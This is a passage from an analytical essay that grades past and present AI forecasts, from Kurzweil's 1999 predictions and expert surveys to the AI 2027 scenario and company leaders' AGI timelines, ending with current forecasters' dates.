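Kurzweil has the longest checkable record of anyone who predicts AGI this decade. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted what the world would be like in 2009. Stuart Armstrong divided these predictions into 172 statements and recruited volunteers, mostly through LessWrong, to score them. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports their scores, and *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) gives Kurzweil's own assessment.

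| Scorer | True or nearly true | False or mostly false | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| A second group of volunteers | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| Kurzweil | 86% | 2% | 12% "partially correct" |

Part of the difference comes from how Kurzweil and Armstrong count predictions. Kurzweil finds 147 in the book, while Armstrong finds 172. An earlier list of Kurzweil's, which IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* discusses, had only 108. Kurzweil also gives himself credit for 12 predictions that he expected to come true within a few years of 2009, but these account for only eight percentage points of his 86%.

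Most of the rest comes from his generous reading of his own words. He had predicted that people would commonly wear computers embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this correct because people clipped iPods to their sleeves and carried gadgets in jackets with many pockets. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He counted the printer on the desk to get close to a dozen, and expected multi-core processors to take the total past twelve. Few readers in 1999 would have understood the predictions this way.

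The volunteers' scores have problems too. Some volunteers may not have known about products that already existed, and vague words such as "common" leave a lot of room for disagreement. Easy predictions can also raise a score. One volunteer marked as false the prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but had to mark as true the prediction that local roads would still be mostly conventional.

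Even 30% is respectable for detailed predictions made ten years ahead, and Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. Kurzweil's longer-range predictions did worse. When 34 volunteers scored 105 of his predictions for 2019, they judged about half plainly false and only about a quarter true or weakly true. He was still quoting the 86% figure in 2017, though he told Fortune (2017) that he had been wrong to expect self-driving cars by 2009.

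One reader who checked many of the predictions commented on *Assessing Kurzweil* that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. Speech recognition and automatic translation became good enough for ordinary conversation, though several years later than he predicted. This record is mildly encouraging for his 2029 prediction, which is mostly about software, but discouraging for the claim that this decade's progress will exceed that of 1900–2020, because that claim depends on physical technology changing quickly.

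### What a run of failures can show

Suppose someone had announced every January since 1957 that AGI would arrive within twenty years. Fifty of those announcements would have failed by now because AGI does not exist yet, so the failures can't help anyone choose between future dates such as 2028 and 2128. If AGI arrived in mid-2028, the last twenty announcements would be right.

A record of false alarms makes the next alarm less informative. Imagine that, before hearing from any experts, we give AGI a 10% chance of arriving within three years. If experts announce that AGI is close 90% of the time when it is, and 10% of the time when it isn't, their announcement should raise our estimate to 50%. If the false alarm rate is 60% instead of 10%, our estimate should rise only to 14%. Even then, the announcement is very weak evidence for AGI rather than evidence against it.

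The starting figure could come from a base rate, meaning how often attempts like this have succeeded before. Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI for about seventy years without success. If we know nothing else about how much effort it takes, a simple rule gives the chance of success in the next stretch of work as

$$\frac{r}{1+r},$$

where $r$ is the effort in that stretch divided by all the effort so far. If every year counts equally, the next three years add 3/70 of the past effort, and the chance of AGI is 4%. But far more people and computers work on AI now than in 1960. If effort has doubled every ten years, the chance is 19%, and if it has doubled every five years, 34%. The same seventy years of failure can therefore support a low estimate or a substantial one, depending on how we measure effort.

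Vinge and Kurzweil also had a measured trend, and computers did keep getting faster. The weakness in their forecasts was the step from fast computers to intelligent ones. Armstrong and Sotala argued that such forecasts work only if AI needs no new insights, because it is very hard to predict when insights will come. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for so long that they thought a solution was probably not close. Mathematicians using AI proved it 14 years later, which supports Armstrong and Sotala's point that insights are hard to predict, but also shows that pessimists can get the date wrong.

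Forecasters can now track what AI can do, such as the length of the software tasks it completes, as well as the speed of the hardware. This is an improvement because a forecaster who misjudges the trend can find out within months. Experts generally predict better when they get quick feedback and can break a problem into parts, and Simon and Good had little chance to do either. But nobody knows what task length or index score would amount to AGI, so forecasters still have to guess at that last step, though it is a smaller step than inferring human-level intelligence from hardware speed.

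Many early optimists also mistakenly thought that a machine able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 magazine article that called this reasoning the "first-step fallacy", because people who had got something simple to work assumed that they were on the way to a useful thinking machine. The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 could do almost nothing else. Today's systems are far more general, but their success in mathematics could mislead forecasters in the same way.

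## Forecasts made since 2020: how they scored and what they say now

Most forecasters since 2020 have underestimated how fast AI would improve, whereas Simon, Good and Minsky overestimated it. The main exception is the heads of AI companies, whose predicted dates have usually been too early. People who expected AI to have little effect on jobs and economic output by now have been right. This record is mild evidence that AGI and superintelligence will arrive in the 2020s, but it is evidence against the claim that this decade's progress will exceed that of 1900–2020.

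### The Millennium Prize forecasts

A large survey of AI researchers has run four times since 2016 (AI Impacts, *FAQ*). In the latest round, in December 2024, more than 1,000 people who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem like those on the Millennium Prize list. Their median answer was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, 21 months after the survey.

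Others expected it sooner, but still gave it low odds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) and the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025 the experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. Todd, who is also on the panel, gave 7% by the end of 2027.

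Some of this pessimism came from the prize's rules. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and many doubtful panelists thought this made a date before 2030 almost impossible, however good AI became. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) also requires the proof to be published in a peer-reviewed journal, and the AI must work alone. The median forecast from 17 users was December 2035.

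Other panelists doubted AI's mathematical ability because they thought these problems needed new concepts that current models could not supply. A quarter of the experts, however, gave at least even odds by 2030. The optimists, who were right about mathematics, often argued that it suits AI because its answers can be verified.

### Superforecasters, experts and AI enthusiasts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs LEAP, held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and subject experts. So far 38 of its 172 questions have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that the superforecasters did worst on AI. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. The superforecasters gave probabilities of 7% to 20% to the results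 AI achieved on three other tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, while the experts gave 21% to 44%.

If we multiply each group's four probabilities together, the experts' probability for the full set of results is about 65 times the superforecasters'. That exaggerates the experts' advantage, because multiplying treats the results as independent, and all four depended on the same improvement in language models.

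Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.6 million tonnes that year, but they captured 0.01 million. The forecasters therefore underestimated progress in software and overestimated it in physical equipment, though two climate technologies are a small sample.

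People who follow AI closely predicted benchmark scores more accurately. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the group's median forecasts were close on most benchmarks but underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half.

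LEAP's experts were further off in their survey of November and December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the experts expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a reader pointed out in a comment that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers, and that earlier models had together already solved three.

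| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% chance | Happened |
| Experts, 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% chance | Happened |
| AI Digest survey | Hard mathematics (FrontierMath), end of 2025 | 40% | 41% |
| AI Digest survey | Software fixes (SWE-bench Verified), end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| AI Digest survey | Simple computer use (OSWorld), end of 2025 | 60% | 73% |
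| AI Digest survey | Security contests (Cybench), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest survey | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30 billion |
| LEAP experts | Hard programming problems, end of 2030 | 33% | 33% within weeks |
| Superforecasters | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Todd | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |

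Todd gives two reasons for his own misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as equal to a rise from 10% to 12%, but when scores grow by steady multiples, it is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

He may have overcorrected on revenue. His median forecast was that the leading companies' annualized revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, which now looks too high. He also forecast that AI would manage six-hour software tasks with 80% success by then, and he considers that forecast on track. That seems generous, since in September he put the best models at about three hours.

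The same figure may improve how some of LEAP's forecasts score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters expected this time horizon to reach about three and a half hours by the end of the year. METR measured a model at just over three hours before the survey closed. The forecast was quite good if the best models are still near three hours, although it had looked like another large underestimate.

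### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made many dated predictions, so its accuracy is unusually easy to check. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened. They found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. Preliminary data raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%.

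The scenario predicted that the best score on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%. The leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. But OpenAI's revenue reached a yearly rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Revenue has since moved further ahead of the scenario, in which the leading company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's rate that month at about $65 billion.

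If reality moves at a fraction $p$ of the scenario's pace, each event takes $1/p$ times as long to arrive. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 and has superintelligence by the end of 2027, 33 months later. Superintelligence would then arrive

$$\frac{33}{p} \text{ months after April 2025.}$$

If progress runs at 65% of the forecast pace, superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. At 75% it would arrive in late 2028, and at 90% in spring 2028. For it to arrive before 2030, progress has to average at least 33/57, or 58%, of the forecast pace.

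However, this assumes that the pace so far will continue. Lifland and Kokotajlo's February estimate, which allowed for slower growth in computation and staff, put full automation of coding in mid-2028 and superintelligence in mid-2030, just after the 2020s end. Also, the scenario's most important predictions are about 2027, when AI takes over the research, and the accuracy of its predictions for 2025 is weak evidence about those.

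The forecasters graded their own work, and some of the grades depended on difficult choices. Their published graph of time horizons contained an error. Progress was 66% as fast as that graph predicted, but 104% as fast as a typical run of the underlying model predicted. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the overall figure from 65% to about 75%. In February, AI's contribution to research was among the measures behind schedule, but by November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, the group judged it five months ahead.

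### Company leaders

AI's best-known optimists look much worse in two collections of public predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest forecasts. By September it had settled five, and only one had come true. On the forum LessWrong, the user jessicata collects predictions every year and grades those that have come due. Most of the predictions about 2025 overestimated AI.

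| Who, and when | Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk of xAI, 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI | AI agents join the workforce | 2025 | Missed, by the Ledger's grading |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed |
| Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, 2025 | AI mathematicians of world class are likely within a year | 2026 | Came true |
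| Musk, 2025 | Superintelligence, "for sure" | End of 2026 | No sign of it |
| Anthropic, 2025 | AI that matches Nobel prizewinners in most fields | Early 2027 | Open |
| Altman, 2025 | AGI will probably arrive in the present US presidential term | January 2029 | Open |

Amodei's forecast was mostly wrong about timing, since AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, though "most" may still mean less than 90%. Whether Altman's forecast missed is debatable, because Anthropic's coding agent was already earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025. Musk's forecast was much further off. A year after his deadline, the best models still can't do many ordinary office jobs to an employer's standard.

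Todd thinks company leaders have been only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when they said six months, readers should have expected six to 18. This rule would have worked for Amodei's forecasts but not for Musk's, and it is less helpful for longer forecasts. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, shortened his estimate for AGI from 3–5 years to 2–3 years (Hunt, 2026, *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*). If AGI could take up to three times as long as he now estimates, it would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035.

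Simply counting hits and misses also favours people who predict distant dates. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, and jessicata marked this false. He was about eight months too early. The AI researchers whose median forecast was 2054 were about 28 years too late, but they would not appear on a list of failed predictions for 2025. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast about mathematics "pure fantasy" when Schmidt made it.

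### Little change in jobs and output

People have also taken up AI faster than forecasters expected. Todd reports that most LEAP forecasts predicted AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment so far. Adoption can grow faster than expected without such an effect because AI is still a small part of the economy. Revenue of $100 billion a year is about 0.1% of world output.

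Predictions that AI would replace workers have done badly for longer. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. According to figures cited in the Ledger, the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster explains why driverless cars would spread slowly, city by city, even if the technology was ready. He compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges.

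Forecasters deserve only limited credit for predicting little change in the economy, because most things change little in a year or two. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that always predicted no change did as well as the individual forecasters. Todd thought there was a substantial chance of AGI by 2030, but like the sceptics, he expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while. The lack of economic disruption so far therefore can't settle who is right about AGI.

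### Who chose the questions

These verdicts depend partly on who picked the forecasts. The AI Digest wrote its survey to track a view much like that of *AI 2027*, in which AI automates AI research. About half of the questions were about benchmarks related to that work. Benchmarks are convenient to ask about, but they favour checkable tasks, where AI improves fastest. They also tend to be tests that models haven't yet mastered and that companies are trying hard to improve on. If the questions had mostly been about planning projects or managing people, forecasters might have looked less pessimistic.

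Lists of public statements have the opposite bias. People who expect nothing remarkable next year rarely say so memorably, so the lists contain too many bold predictions. jessicata acknowledges that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. Todd selected forecasts for an article arguing that almost everyone had underestimated AI, though he acknowledged that his own revenue forecast might prove too high.

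LEAP has the best design because experts, superforecasters and the public all answer the same questions before the outcomes are known. But the results so far don't show whose AGI date to trust. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with views about long-term risks.

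### What forecasters say now

The AI Futures Project has moved its dates earlier at every update this year. The table gives median forecast dates for an automated coder, an AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The January and April figures come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
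| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In November they and their co-authors forecast that a more advanced system, the superhuman AI researcher, would probably arrive in 2027. News reports in October that gave Kokotajlo's date as 2034 relied on an old revision of his forecast.

Several revisions in the same direction suggest that the first ones were too small, though Kokotajlo had moved his dates later during 2025. Some of the changes came from judgement rather than new measurements. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that in April he cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The uncertainty around the medians is also large. In August Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive before June 2027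 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

Other groups have also brought their dates forward. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, found a median date for machines that beat people at every task that was 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before.

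| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI) | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Dario Amodei | 2026 | "Powerful AI", smarter than Nobel prizewinners in most fields | 2027 or 2028, if scaling laws hold |
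| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI with the full cognitive range of the human brain | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Metaculus | Early 2026 | AGI, by the site's own criteria | About 2033 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every desk job | Median 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
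| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines beat people at every task | Median 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Every occupation fully automatable | Median 2116 |

The AI Futures Project's dates assume no major deliberate slowdown, while LEAP's assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, with a median date of 2050 if it happens, so the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%. The experts also gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 on the same condition, or about 20% overall, so their chance of AGI before 2030 must be lower still. People can misread questions about what a panel will agree on. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first LEAP report after an error over a question of this kind, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

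The LEAP and AI Futures Project forecasts are some twenty years apart, and most of that gap reflects real disagreement rather than different definitions. LEAP's AGI must be on sale and do at least 90% of the tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. That is stricter than TED-AI in some ways and more lenient in others, but the two definitions are close. Some of the disagreement may come from timing, because LEAP's survey ended before Astra, the Navier–Stokes proof and METR's report on Anthropic. The rest is probably about whether AI will keep speeding up its own development.

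The earlier errors are a good reason to expect LEAP's dates to move closer, but they don't show by how much. AI solved a Millennium problem in about 6% of the time that researchers had expected. If AGI also took only 6% of the predicted 24 years, it would arrive in late 2027. But the same ratio may not apply, because mathematics turned out to be one of the subjects that suited AI best, while AGI requires the skills that suit it worst.

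Few forecasters have addressed whether this decade's progress will exceed that of 1900–2020. The closest question, from LEAP, is about AI's impact on society by 2040. Experts gave a 35% chance that the impact would be comparable to that of electricity, 24% to that of agriculture and 11% to that of the rise of humans. Even the last two outcomes could take until 2040, ten years after the 2020s end.
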